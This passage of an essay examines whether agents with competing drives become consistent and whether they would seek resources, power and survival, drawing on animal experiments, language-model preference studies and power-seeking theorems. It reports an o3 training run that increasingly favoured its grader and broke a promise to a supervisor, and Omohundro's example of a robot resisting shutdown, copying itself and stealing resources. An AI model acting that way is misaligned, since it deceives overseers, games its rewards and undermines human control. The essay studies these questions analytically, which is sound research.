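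Petersen concludes that full completion will not occur. Thornley (2024) is less confident. *The Shutdown Problem* proposes incomplete preferences as a way to keep AI agents willing to be shut down, but Thornley still expects that a wide enough variety of choices would make such agents behave as if their preferences were complete. Thornley also points out that an agent has a reason to protect its preferences from change, because a later self with different preferences would pursue other things, but no similar reason to protect a gap in them. It might therefore fill its gaps even though nothing forces it to, especially since filling them is one way to avoid dominated strategies. Thornley's caution seems more appropriate for agents made of competing drives, because Petersen's strongest limit rarely applies to them.

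### When merging benefits every part

In Wentworth and Lorell's argument, the members do better than they would in a deadlock. A harder test is whether each member would do better in a merged agent than if it controlled the body alone. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out when every member passes this test.

They model a subagent as a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. The probabilities represent both what the subagent would bring about if it acted alone and what it values, because its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the outcome's probability. They chose the logarithm because language model training usually rewards high log-probabilities. A subagent gains from a merger if its expected utility is higher under the merged probabilities than under its own.

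One way to merge the subagents' probabilities is linear pooling, which takes their weighted average. Another is logarithmic pooling, which raises each subagent's probability for an outcome to the power of that subagent's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that they add up to 1 across all outcomes. Logarithmic pooling is the counterpart of a weighted sum of utilities, because multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms.

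With only two outcomes, a merger can never benefit one subagent without hurting another, because the merged probability always lies between the two original ones. Suppose one subagent gives eating a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.6, and the alternative is drinking. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives eating about 0.71. Both subagents favour eating, so the one at 0.6 gains and the one at 0.8 loses. If they had favoured different outcomes, both would have lost.

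With three outcomes, there can be. Let hunger give sleeping a probability of 0.90, eating 0.08 and drinking 0.02, and let thirst give them 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. With equal weights, this is how hunger fares:

| Who controls the body | Sleep | Eat | Drink | Hunger's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger alone | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | −0.375 |
| Linear pool | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.417 |
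| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 |

The figures for thirst are the same with eating and drinking swapped, so both drives gain from logarithmic pooling. It takes probability from the outcomes on which they disagree and moves some of it to sleeping, which both value most. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling, which they compare to letting a randomly chosen subagent act as dictator, can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off, for any number of outcomes.

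Merging subagents into one agent can benefit all of them, but it doesn't always. Lee and colleagues show that some groups of subagents cannot all gain, whatever weights they are given. Splitting an agent into near-copies of itself also cannot make every copy better off. But when a merger does benefit every part, the merged agent can change slightly and still be divided into parts that all gain.

The impossibility results don't show that drives would refuse to merge. In the pizza case, David alone would average 3.0 and John alone 2.5, so the contract that gives them 2.5 and 2.0 fails Lee and colleagues' test, although both have good reason to sign it. A drive that faces a deadlock may accept much less than full control. The possibility results concern agents that act partly at random. The gains in the table above arise only because hunger, acting alone, sometimes drinks, and a drive that always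 brought about its favourite outcome could never gain by sharing the body.

Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from a merger while one of its own subagents loses, which raises a difficulty for any account of bargaining between drives. If hunger consists of separate appetites for salt, sugar and protein, a settlement that benefits hunger as a whole may be bad for the appetite for salt. They also prove that any agent of this kind can be split into any number of different subagents whose pooled probabilities match its own, so its behaviour alone cannot show which parts would have to agree.

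## Whether selection and training make choices consistent: animals and language models

Drives that cannot plan cannot make the kind of contract that Wentworth and Lorell describe, so if they end up on a single scale of value, something else has to put them there. Grace lists three ways this could happen. An agent that notices conflicts among its preferences may reform them. The process that produces agents, whether design or selection for success, may favour consistent ones. Or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones.

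Grace gives the example of an assistant bot that buys a gym membership for its user. It accepts one at $5 a week, switches to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. If it weighed quality against cost differently each time, it has a reason to settle the conflict, like the couple stuck in the parked car, and its makers and user have the same reason to change it.

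Grace expects such repairs to leave an agent much as it was, but less wasteful. An agent that was undecided about trading between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one would probably end up valuing a red ball at about twelve blue ones, rather than start wanting some elaborate sequence of trades. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and points out that hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution have not made humans consistent.

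### Bees, jays and a slime mould

Some honey bees make inconsistent choices despite their species' long history of natural selection. In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, Shafir (1994) offered bees pairs of artificial flowers of four types, A to D, which differed in how much nectar they held and how deep a bee had to reach for it. Some bees preferred A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A.

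*Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays* (Waite, 2001) reports a shorter circle of preferences. The birds could take one raisin from 28 centimetres inside a tube, two from 42 centimetres or three from 56. They preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but none of them preferred one to three. They would not go another 14 centimetres for one extra raisin, but seemed willing to go another 28 for two. No fixed score for each option can produce this pattern. A rule like the one Tversky studied can, if the birds choose by depth when the options differ by one raisin and consider the number of raisins only when the difference is larger.

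Such effects do not require a brain. Latty and Beekman (2011), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested a slime mould, a single cell that creeps towards food and avoids light. Its choices between pairs of foods were transitive. When offered a rich food under a light and a middling food in the dark, it chose each about equally often. Then the researchers added a poor food, also in the dark and so plainly worse than the middling one. The slime mould now chose the middling food about three times as often as the rich one.

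A simple arbitration rule would have this result. Suppose the foods have strengths of 5, 3 and 1, and each drive scores the options from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best. With two options, the rich food gets 1 for strength and 0 for darkness, the middling food gets the reverse, and they tie. Adding the poor food lowers the bottom of the strength scale from 3 to 1, so the middling food now scores 0.5 for strength instead of 0. Its total rises to 1.5, while the rich food's stays at 1. Scoring options against each other is easy because it requires no fixed standard for food or light, but it makes the choice between two foods depend on what else is available.

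### Hunger, and food that does not last

Some of these inconsistencies may come from how the experiments are run. A researcher can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them. If one set of options includes a poor one, the animal may eat less while it learns and be hungrier when tested. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) examined this in starlings in *State-dependent decisions cause apparent violations of rationality in animal choice*. Adding an inferior option changed the birds' choices between the other two when it also changed their state, but not when the researchers removed the difference in state.

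A utility function that includes hunger would fit these starlings, but it explains the other cases less easily. Grey jays store raisins for later, so their current hunger should matter less, and the slime mould did not need long training.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) give a different explanation in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*. They show that an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain can have circular preferences and change its choice when an inferior option appears, because its present options carry information about what it will be able to eat next. The available food may soon vanish, or other food may appear.

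A simplified case shows how this works. An animal wants to eat as much as possible before dark, and no other food is about. Each item disappears unless the animal starts on it in time:

| Food | Units of energy | Minutes to eat | Disappears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 minute |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 minute |
| C | 6 | 4 | 3 minutes |

When the animal is offered A and B, it can have only one of them, so it takes B, which is larger. It takes C over B for the same reason. When it is offered A and C, it takes A first because C will still be there when it finishes. This gives it 10 units in all, compared with 6 if it started with C. It therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. It also takes A when all three are present, although it would take B if C were missing.

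This animal ranks whole meals consistently, and its preferences look circular only to an observer who treats single items as the outcomes. The jays and the slime mould may be using rules that work well in a world like this and that they cannot switch off in a laboratory. Neither experiment tested that, and evolutionary explanations of this kind are easy to invent. Still, the model shows that we cannot conclude from these experiments alone that selection has failed to make animals consistent. Selection may have made their choices consistent with respect to meals or descendants, even if their choices between single items, such as raisins, look inconsistent.

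### When the whole lineage shares one fate

Selection can even favour agents that settle the same conflict differently on different occasions. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) adapts an evolutionary model by Brennan and Lo to AI agents choosing between two objectives. Selection acts on lineages, such as all the deployed copies of a model, and the copies inherit a probability of choosing one objective over the other. In each generation, only one choice succeeds, the same one for every copy, and copies that made the other choice are discarded.

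Suppose doing the assigned task succeeds in 70 per cent of generations and a different choice succeeds in the rest. Each successful copy leaves two successors, and the others leave none. A copy that maximised its expected number of successors would always do the task, since that gives it 1.4 on average. But a lineage of such copies dies out in the first generation that favours the other choice. If each copy instead does the task with a probability of 0.7, the lineage grows to 1.4 times its size in generations that favour the task and shrinks to 0.6 times its size in the others. After seven generations of the first kind and three of the second, it is 2.3 times its original size. With a probability of 0.9, it would be half its original size.

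The best probability of doing the task is exactly the frequency with which it pays off. Selection in this model therefore favours copies that look undecided between their objectives, as the hungry and thirsty mice did. This result depends on all copies sharing the same luck. If each copy had its own luck, a large lineage that always did the task would grow by a factor of about 1.4 every generation and soon outnumber the others. Copies share their luck when developers replace a whole model at once, and come closer to having separate luck when users each pick their own agent.

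### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions and see whether one scale fits the answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and it had to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, several times.

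They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and chose the values that best predicted the answers. In their formula, the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 92 per cent of the time.

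This passes the test that the twitching robot's utility function failed, because the formula has only 1,000 numbers with which to fit the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. The researchers also checked its predictions against answers they had not used to fit it, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent.

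Consistency extended beyond simple pairs. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on 20 small scenarios in which one situation was more likely than another to lead to a good result. Larger models tended to value each situation according to its likely results, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

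These results are strong evidence that a single scale describes much of such models' stated preferences, but weaker evidence that those preferences are complete. The researchers treated confident answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that must reply "A" or "B" cannot report that two outcomes are incomparable. An agent that cannot rank two outcomes could still choose the same one every time.

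The source of the consistency is also unclear. The utilities of different models became more alike as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because their training data overlaps. A model that learns a widely shared ranking from human writing will give consistent answers without having any conflict of its own to resolve. That would be a fourth route to consistency, and it needs no pressure against waste.

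One of Mazeika and colleagues' findings points to inconsistency over time. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls quickly at first and then slowly, and the fit was better for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these models give weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting also leads agents to abandon their plans, as happens when their drives operate over different time horizons. Suppose a sum is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.1 × the delay in months. Then $1,000 now beats $1,500 in a year, which is worth $682. If both payments are two years further off, the larger one is worth more, at $326 against $294. An agent that applied this curve afresh every month would plan to wait for the larger sum and then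 change its mind. The study did not test whether the models do so.

### Would a better version still win?

If a model prefers an adequate generator to a pet parrot, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the parrot. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to test whether preferences like those in the earlier study carry over to new cases. They took outcomes from that study and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, changing one feature at a time. After checks by people and another model, they kept 100 of these sets.

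They compared every version with 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times, ten in each order. A ladder and a statement together give a curve of seven win rates. The curve passes if the win rate never falls from one version to the next. These are the percentages of curves that passed for the six models tested both with and without time to reason before answering:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
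|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The average over all 16 versions tested was 59.5 per cent. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time. A model could therefore prefer the excellent generator to the adequate one, the adequate one to the parrot, and the parrot to the excellent one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent such models are, and that coherence does not simply grow with size, since the middle model of the GPT-5.4 family did best.

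The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because one scale can predict most of a model's choices and still get the fine detail wrong. A curve has six steps and fails if it falls at any of them. If falls were equally likely at every step and independent of each other, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that about one step in twelve was a fall. The general trend was also strong. When Ajayi and colleagues used a version's place on the ladder to help predict answers they had held back, the predictions were well above chance for 95 per cent of ladders.

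Another weakness of the pass rate is that flat curves pass. If a model always chooses the parrot, its curve never falls. That choice can be reasonable, because the parrot may beat even the best generator, but it does not show that the model's choices depend on the generator's quality. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, and its curves were notably flat. Its choices showed a reliable trend in only 58 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for Nano without reasoning, which had one of the lowest pass rates.

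The study's most interesting result for Grace's argument is the effect of reasoning. Time to reason lets a model notice a conflict and resolve it, which is a small version of an agent reforming itself. Reasoning raised the pass rate of every GPT-5.4 model by 17 to 33 points, but it also made reliable trends less common in those models, so part of the gain may come from flatter curves. In GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered the pass rate by nearly nine points.

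Training after the first stage of learning from text might matter more. The version of GLM-4.5 that had only this first stage passed 10.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for the finished model without reasoning. However, the researchers scored the unfinished version by the probabilities it gave to each answer, so even tiny falls in probability counted as failures. Such falls don't show up when a model answers only "A" or "B". A smooth rising curve fitted the unfinished version's results about as well as it fitted the finished model's.

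Ajayi and colleagues also found more consistency on some subjects than others. With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89 per cent for questions about life and species, 43 per cent for religion and 39 per cent for personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the texts they learned from. If so, a model's preferences would conflict on subjects where people disagree, much as if it had taken one drive from each side. But the set had only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so this is a suggestion that still needs testing.

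### What reinforcement learning adds

Text may give a model its first preferences, but reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever earns a high score. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intended will, in most cases, behave identically to one whose goal is to please its grader, the automated process that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these goals by changing what models believed about the grader.

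The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. If both copies wrote in the style their own grader was said to prefer, they were following the grader. The documents had to give the grader and users opposite preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference may infer that users share it. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right one, though it often failed for the model trained to please users.

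Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

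A further test set honesty against finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These are the percentages of cases in which it did so:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
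| Late | 87 | 9 |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing did not create the late model's dishonesty, since the model had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. The opposite belief nearly eliminated the dishonesty.

An observer trying to work out how much this model valued honesty would get two very different answers. A simpler description fits both, which is that the model does what it thinks the grader rewards. Reinforcement learning may therefore be making models more consistent in seeking the grader's approval, while their choices between honesty and success still vary with what they believe the grader rewards.

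The model may still have goals other than approval. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do only in some settings, for instance in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. On this view, reward-seeking is one drive among others, and certain settings activate it.

The drive also doesn't appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to contradict the o3 result, but it shows that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't always produce the drive.

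One relevant difference could be the variety of training. *Physics of RL* uses a small mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that every 100 successful uses double a strategy's weight, and that each task has its own simple habit, which starts out 200 times as common as reasoning about the grader. After 1,000 rounds of one task, both have doubled ten times, so the habit is still 200 times as common. If the 1,000 rounds are spread evenly over ten tasks, each habit doubles only once. Reasoning about the grader works in all ten tasks, so it doubles ten times and becomes about two and a half times as common as any one habit.

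Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, replaces such sketches with a general framework. It splits the change in a trait's frequency during training into the separate pressures behind it, so that researchers can measure them. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. As in Grace's argument, this is selection for success, but here it favours generality. A general drive can spread because it is useful everywhere, without removing any conflict between existing drives.

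### Drives that settle only some of their conflicts

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), predicts that learned drives survive in this way. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts, and reward strengthens it when it has contributed to success. A child who has enjoyed juice learns to reach for it when some is near, and later to plan how to get it. The child acquires other shards from other experiences, but does not acquire the goal of maximizing reward.

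Supporters of shard theory accept that an intelligent agent will deal with conflicts between its shards when it notices them. But they don't expect it to replace the shards with a single utility function, because that choice would depend on its current shards, and the change would sacrifice things that some of them now protect. They also point out that evolutionary selection for descendants gave mammals fear and a desire for play and friendship for their own sake, rather than a single desire for descendants.

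Critics answer that animals are a poor guide to AI because they cannot rewrite themselves. An AI system that could inspect its own shards would see that they interfered with each other, and would refine them until it was close enough to a utility maximizer for practical purposes. Even a system that did not modify itself might build a maximizer by putting a capable mind inside a loop that scores plans and picks the best. Supporters reply that nobody knows how to design a competent maximizer, and that training produces something else. Their reply applies to present methods, and capable AI systems might find new ones.

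The dispute is partly about how much an agent can gain from consistent choices, which depends on what its drives share. Suppose a robot has one drive for clean floors and another for tidy shelves, each active in its own room, and ten units of charge a day. If the benefit to each drive is the square root of the charge spent on it, nine units are worth 3 and one unit is worth 1. A robot that spends nine units on the floors one day and nine on the shelves the next provides each drive with a benefit of 4 over the two days. An even split on both days would provide each with 4.47. The changing trade-off between floors and shelves reduces the benefit to both drives, even though they are never active in the same room and neither benefits from the other's work.

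If the robot instead had a separate battery for each room, it would gain nothing from a common rate, and neither drive would have a reason to change. Shard theory therefore seems most plausible for drives that have little to trade, while its critics' case seems stronger where drives depend on the same limited supply. Competition adds to the pressure for consistency there. Grace suggests that it would favour consistency about the resources an agent needs to survive, even in a creature that has nothing that deserves to be called a preference.

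## Whether agents with competing drives would seek resources, power and survival

Competition may lead agents to make consistent choices about the resources that keep them running. That consistency would not determine how much of those resources they would try to get, or what they would do to other agents in the process.

In an influential paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. These drives are conclusions that a planning system would reach about how to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, whereas hunger is part of how an animal works. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot built to play chess. It will resist being turned off, because it could then play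 no more chess. It will also copy itself onto other computers and steal resources, because more machines and energy would let it play more or better chess.

The talk also considers a robot meant to play both chess and checkers, which has to weigh one goal against the other. Omohundro expected such a system to end up with a single utility function, because it would look for every weakness in itself, including those that nobody yet exploits. But the argument about the off switch doesn't require a single utility function, because a robot with separate drives for chess and checkers can't play either game when it is off.

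Nick Bostrom's statement of 2012, which later writers usually quote, has two parts. It begins with the claim that some things would help an agent achieve its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these and adds a stronger claim, which the argument for catastrophe needs:

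- Certain things are useful for many goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

An agent may not seek resources or power even if they would help it achieve its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become one because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. An AI system whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first. Even the claim that resources and power promote most goals depends on what it means to promote a goal, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions whether existing accounts support a dangerous version of the instrumental convergence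 thesis.

### Counting goals

The best-known attempt to prove something of this kind is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, can see which state it is in, and receives a reward that depends on the state. They define the power of a state as

((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of (the best achievable value from that state − the reward in that state),

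where γ is the discount factor and the average covers many possible reward functions. Subtracting the current reward leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward it finds there. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3. With nine places, the power is 9/10.

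They argue mainly by counting reward functions. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can die, get a cherry or get an apple. Dying is best if death is worth 10, a cherry 5 and an apple 0, but four of the six ways to assign these values to the outcomes make a fruit best. Swapping death's value with a fruit's turns any reward function that favours death into one that favours staying alive.

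Turner and colleagues extend this to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent can settle in any of several states, then for any reward function, at least half of the ways to rearrange its rewards among states make it best to avoid settling in a given one. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it. The same result implies that a robot will tend not to idle forever on a given spot in a room, so it doesn't show a particular aversion to shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

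*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents can tend to seek power without behaving optimally, if they meet a condition called retargetability. The condition compares a small set of outcomes, such as death, with a larger set, such as the two fruits. A way of choosing is retargetable from the small set to the large one if, whenever it favours the small set, some rearrangement of its settings makes it favour the large one. If *n* different rearrangements always do this, and no two of them ever produce the same settings, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the large set as favour the small one.

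This is how some rules fare in Pac-Man under the six assignments of 10, 5 and 0:

| Rule | Fruit more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Take the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Favour better outcomes, with some randomness | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Take any outcome worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

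The fourth rule is a form of Simon's satisficing, so settling for "good enough" does not avoid the result. Averaged over the six assignments, every rule except the last leads to a fruit two thirds of the time, as does picking an outcome at random. The tendency therefore comes from the number of outcomes on each side, not from the agent's rationality. Capability lets the agent reach whichever outcome it has picked.

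### Which arbitration rules qualify

In an agent with several drives, each drive assigns its own value to each outcome. Swapping death with the cherry then means swapping the values that every drive assigns to them. Any rule that uses only these values will choose the cherry after the swap if it chose death before. Weighted sums, strongest bids, strict priority and the smallest worst loss use only these values, so they are all retargetable, although only the weighted sum is a form of expected-utility maximization. Majority voting is also retargetable if it settles circular results by a fair draw. The theorem can therefore apply to an agent even if no single utility function describes its drives.

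The veto rule is an exception because it favours the state the agent is already in. If two drives rank three outcomes in opposite orders, every change is worse for one of them, so the agent stays where it is under all six rearrangements. If the two rankings are independent, it stays in about 61 per cent of cases, compared with a third under a weighted sum. With five drives, the veto rule keeps it there in 94 per cent of cases. Such an agent therefore keeps running if it would do so without acting, and usually lets itself be shut down if it would have to act to prevent it.

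Reactive robots are an exception for a different reason. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish rules that choose among final outcomes from rules that choose among immediate actions. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that every first move except down is fatal. Most rearrangements of the values of final outcomes then lead the player down, to safety, but most rearrangements of the values of the moves lead to death. The wheeled robot's saliences belonged to behaviours, like the values of the moves. If only one of a robot's five behaviours takes it to a charger, most rearrangements of its saliences will take it somewhere else.

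### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad shows how easily the number of states can change. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Accepting this result means that designers can easily remove the danger. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, but that objection implies that the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

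Drives strengthen this objection because they assign the same value to many states. For thirst, a full tank in the kitchen is worth the same as a full tank in the hall. Rearranging these values state by state would usually produce something unrecognizable as a drive, such as a thirst satisfied by three litres or seven but not by five. Few designers would build such a thing, and evolution would not keep it.

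Thorstad also objects that rearranged versions of an agent's values don't affect what the agent does. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, it isn't luck that they lack the opposite preference, and adding blackmail and murder to their options doesn't make them more likely to commit a crime. This objection is strong when training gives an agent roughly the values its designers intended. It is weaker when the designers have little idea what values they have produced. Turner and colleagues note that designers try to specify good rewards but may find it hard to specify ones that don't encourage power-seeking.

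Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and still finds little support for the thesis. In this model, the agent may care about anything that differs between two courses of action, including the actions themselves. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might also dislike taking time off to seize more computers. When desires are random in this way, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options, so it has no general tendency to seek resources or protect its life.

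Gallow does find three weaker tendencies. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In many situations it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, although *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It also favours actions that allow more choices later. For example, if someone offers it five prizes one at a time, it will take the first only if it wants that one most, so it waits four times out of five. This tendency can conflict with survival. In a game of Russian roulette where every survivor may play again, the agent is biased towards playing because playing leads to more choices than walking away.

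Gallow's even odds depend on desires that are much more detailed than most drives. A robot's need for charge is set by its battery level, whether the robot plugged itself in, carried a spare or took another robot's charger. If all its drives are of this kind, only the time and energy required would discourage it from getting charge in an unpleasant way. So Gallow's result may be correct for an arbitrary mind but still understate how many agents with bodily needs would seek the same few resources.

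### How much to store

A drive that is satisfied at a certain level gives an agent no reason to use more than that, but the agent may still have a reason to store more. Suppose that a robot needs one unit of energy a day and that its supply has a 0.2 probability of failing on any given day, whatever happened the day before. Running out counts as a loss of 1 for the robot, and each stored unit counts as a loss of 0.01 for its other drives, because it takes time to collect and is heavy to carry.

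| Units stored | Risk of an outage that outlasts the store | Cost to the other drives | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.03 | 0.0316 |

The first unit reduces the risk by 0.16 and the second by 0.032, and both are worth storing. The third reduces it by only 0.0064, which is too little to justify storing it, so the robot stops at two. If storing a unit took nothing away from the other drives, the robot would never stop, because each further unit removes four fifths of the remaining risk. The other drives therefore limit the store, and satiation alone would not.

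This limit is fairly robust. With a penalty of 1 for running out, the robot stores two units. It would store five if the penalty were 100, and eleven if it were a million. If the penalty for storing each unit were a tenth as large, with the penalty for running out still at 1, it would store four. The store grows this slowly because each added unit greatly reduces the risk of running out.

But the limit also depends on the arbitration rule. The robot above adds up the harm to all its drives. If avoiding an outage had strict priority, the robot would keep storing as if storage did no harm to the other drives. Strict priority can therefore produce hoarding even when the need is easy to satisfy. If each drive had a veto, the others would block even the first unit, which prevents sixteen times as much harm as it causes.

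A store also protects only against temporary outages. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the robot's energy supplier will cut it off for good, and that this would mean a loss of 100. No store would help for long, but control over the supply would remove the risk. That control would be worth up to 1, which is as much as the robot would lose by storing a hundred units. A robot that has no use for a large store may therefore still have a strong reason to control its energy supply, which would take it from seeking resources to seeking power over someone else.

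Pursuing one drive interferes with others because one body cannot do everything at once. An agent that could copy itself, as Omohundro's chess robot does, could have one copy collect energy while another kept working, so storing energy would interfere less with its other drives. Gallow warns against assuming that the drawbacks are small for a highly intelligent agent, because a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, and nobody knows what that is. If we know an agent's drives, however, we can work out which drawbacks a second body would remove.

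### Means that serve every drive

Drives that compete over how a robot uses energy may all benefit from its having energy. Suppose that five drives each lose 1 when the robot runs out, because it can do nothing for any of them without power. The total loss from an outage is now 5, so the third unit prevents an expected loss of 0.032 and is worth storing. Adding drives has made the robot store more energy, even though the drives can conflict over more things.

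Tarsney (2025) generalizes this point in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney describes a situation by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about from it, and counts one situation as more powerful than another if its set contains all of the other's lotteries and more. An expected-utility maximizer with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful situation. The agent is certain to choose it if the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, because it can then improve on every lottery in the smaller set, whatever its goals.

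This applies to each drive separately if each maximizes expected utility. If an agent gains more options of every kind, every drive benefits, so the agent would accept them even if each drive had a veto. Competing drives hold an agent back only when they conflict, and they are least likely to conflict over whether to acquire general-purpose resources.

However, a drive gains from new options only if it has some say in how the agent uses them. In the earlier example, eating is worth 10 to the animal's hunger drive and 0 to its thirst drive, drinking is worth 0 and 9, and the spot between food and water is worth 6 to each. If the animal can reach only the spot, both drives get 6. If it can also reach the food and water and follows the strongest bid, it will eat, and thirst will get nothing. A thirst drive that could foresee this would oppose the new options. Tarsney's agent never faces this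 problem, because it knows its goals will be the same when it makes later choices. An agent can therefore be less interested in power when its drives cannot count on sharing the benefits. A fixed agreement about how to share them would remove that restraint.

Survival seems to be the clearest case of a means shared by agents with different goals. Tarsney reasons that a dead agent can no longer affect anything, while a living one could get the same result by doing nothing, so staying alive only adds options. Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealization, and it fits agents with bodily needs poorly. An animal that does nothing gets hungry. A robot switched off with full tanks may stay at its set points indefinitely, while a running robot uses up its supplies. If a robot's only goal is to stay close to its set points, and the time when it is off counts, it has a reason to prefer being switched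 off. Omohundro's chess robot has no such reason, because its goal is to play chess, which it can do only while running.

### Agents that do not plan

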